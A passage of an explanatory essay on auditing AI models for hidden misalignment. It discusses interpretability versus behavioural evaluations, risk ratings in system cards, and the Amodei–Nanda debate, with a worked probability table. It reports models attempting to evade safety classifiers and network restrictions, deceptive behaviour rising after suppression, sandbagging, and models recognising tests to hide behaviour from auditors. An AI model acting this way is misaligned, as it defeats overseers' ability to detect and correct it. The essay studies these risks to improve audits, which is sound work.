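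Other explanations come from a second model, such as an activation verbalizer or an agent that summarises an investigation. Researchers need to test these as carefully as heat maps. For a verbalizer, a placebo would be a description of activations from an unrelated conversation. A stricter comparison would be a description that another model writes from the transcript alone. If investigators do equally well with the transcript-based description, the verbalizer has added nothing they couldn't have learned from reading the transcript. Every report from an automated investigator is also an explanation that somebody has to test, so automation adds to the work.

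### Few independent models

A company may run its model through thousands of scenarios, but it is still testing one model. Earlier models provide some further evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives four reasons for thinking that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both undetected and pervasive, as opposed to appearing only in certain contexts:

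| Reason | What it suggests about such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training that researchers deliberately designed to cause trouble | Somewhat unlikely |
| The particular training processes used for these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

Four moderately strong reasons can together justify "very unlikely" if they would fail independently. The first and last probably overlap. Anthropic presumably regards its earlier models as free of such misalignment partly because of those models' alignment assessments, so a weakness in the assessment method would affect both reasons.

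Even reliable knowledge of earlier models would leave much uncertainty. If each model had a one-in-four chance of being misaligned, ten in a row would still be sound about 6 percent of the time (0.75¹⁰). Successive Claude models also aren't independent, since a company reuses much of its data and many of its methods. Automated investigators can easily add and repeat scenarios, but this doesn't increase the number of independently trained models.

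### Interpretability in audits before release

Anthropic's system cards include a white-box section, and its position shows that the company uses interpretability largely to check whether the behavioural results are trustworthy. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, the alignment assessment takes up about 40 pages. About five of these analyse the model's internals, under the heading "Reliability of this assessment". The other sections cover training data, internal use, simulated scenarios and honesty.

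In that card, Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk as very low. Its monitors had detected Opus 5 trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions they covered. They detected no sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests) and no evasion of oversight.

The rating changed within weeks, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at low instead of very low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the company disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The change came from the models' behavior, and the card's summary cites no finding from their activations. The card for Opus 5.5, three weeks later, kept the rating at low and referred to the August risk report for the reasoning.

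Internal evidence had less effect on the release of Opus 4.7. Anthropic published its finding that deceptive behaviour rose after suppression, but still released the model. All Things How reports that Anthropic said the rise needed more work, and that it had not fully resolved the question before release.

OpenAI released Astra and added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use that involves tools. Its safety overview for the model relies on behavioural evaluations, attempts to break the model's safeguards, and monitoring of its actions and chain of thought, and doesn't mention any findings from activations. But the overview says that the decline in monitorability shows the importance of auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought, and reading activations is an obvious candidate.

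Outside testing has not filled this gap. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 through an API for ten business days. It focused on whether the model was dramatically speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and did not assess the model's alignment in its summary. API access is normally black-box, so an outside team could not use it to repeat a white-box analysis.

In its November assessment of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic again rated the risk as low and listed interpretability alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating but describes such judgements as "ultimately a function of vibes." He argues that Anthropic gathers a lot of data but has no stated rule for turning it into a rating. Without such a rule, outsiders can't tell how different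 the white-box results would have had to be to change the decision.

### Whether auditors should rely on interpretability

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the most ambitious case for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He argues that a model's behaviour is unreliable evidence of deception because a deceptive model would hide its deception. He compares relying on behaviour to finding out whether people are terrorists by asking them. He adds that people can't settle the debate about deceptive AI while nobody can catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts.

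His long-term aim is a "brain scan" that is very likely to find a wide range of problems, including dishonesty and a tendency to seek power. Developers would scan a model, change its training and scan it again, as a doctor uses an MRI before and after treatment. In support, he cites the discovery of more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model and of the first circuits, which trace the steps between an input and an answer. He also points to an auditing game in which some of the successful teams used interpretability tools.

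Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is at most 3 percent of them. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years, but feared that extremely capable AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither interpretability nor black-box methods are likely to give highly reliable assurance about systems more capable than people. Interpretability tools make errors and leave parts of a model unexplained, so an auditor who finds no deception can't be sure there is none. He still considers interpretability work worthwhile as one of several layers of protection.

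The practical difference between the two positions is how much a clean result should reassure an auditor. If p is the chance that a model is deceptive before the audit and d is the fraction of deceptive models that the audit detects, then, leaving false alarms aside,

P(deceptive | clean result) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

With p at 10 percent, the results are:

| Deceptive models that the audit detects | Chance that a model with a clean result is deceptive |
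|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

An audit in the bottom row would be close to Amodei's scan, while one in the first or second row would be a useful extra check but no basis for confidence. Nobody knows which row describes current tools, because measuring d requires a set of models known to be deceptive. Researchers can plant deception, but detection rates depend heavily on how they plant it, as Szablewski and colleagues found with harmless behaviours.

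The experiments so far favour Nanda's view. In AuditBench, white-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones, even though the researchers had trained every target not to admit its behaviour. This also weakens Amodei's argument that behaviour can't reveal what a model conceals, though the targets were less capable than the models that worry him. A more capable model might hide its behaviour in conversation but still leave traces of it in its activations.

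A model that recognises a test may behave perfectly in every scenario, so adding scenarios won't expose it. Its activations may still show the recognition, as the Opus 4.7 result suggests. This is the best reason to keep interpretability in an audit even if it detects only a minority of problems. Extra auditing methods help most when they fail on different models. A white-box tool that catches one in five models that recognise tests could add more than a second behavioural test that catches most of the models the first already found.

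Both men's later positions are also consistent with a limited role for interpretability. In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues announced that they were shifting from reverse-engineering whole networks to methods that help with specific safety problems. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to pace the development of frontier AI. He had argued in 2025 that a lead of even one or two years over China could give interpretability time to mature before the most powerful systems arrive.
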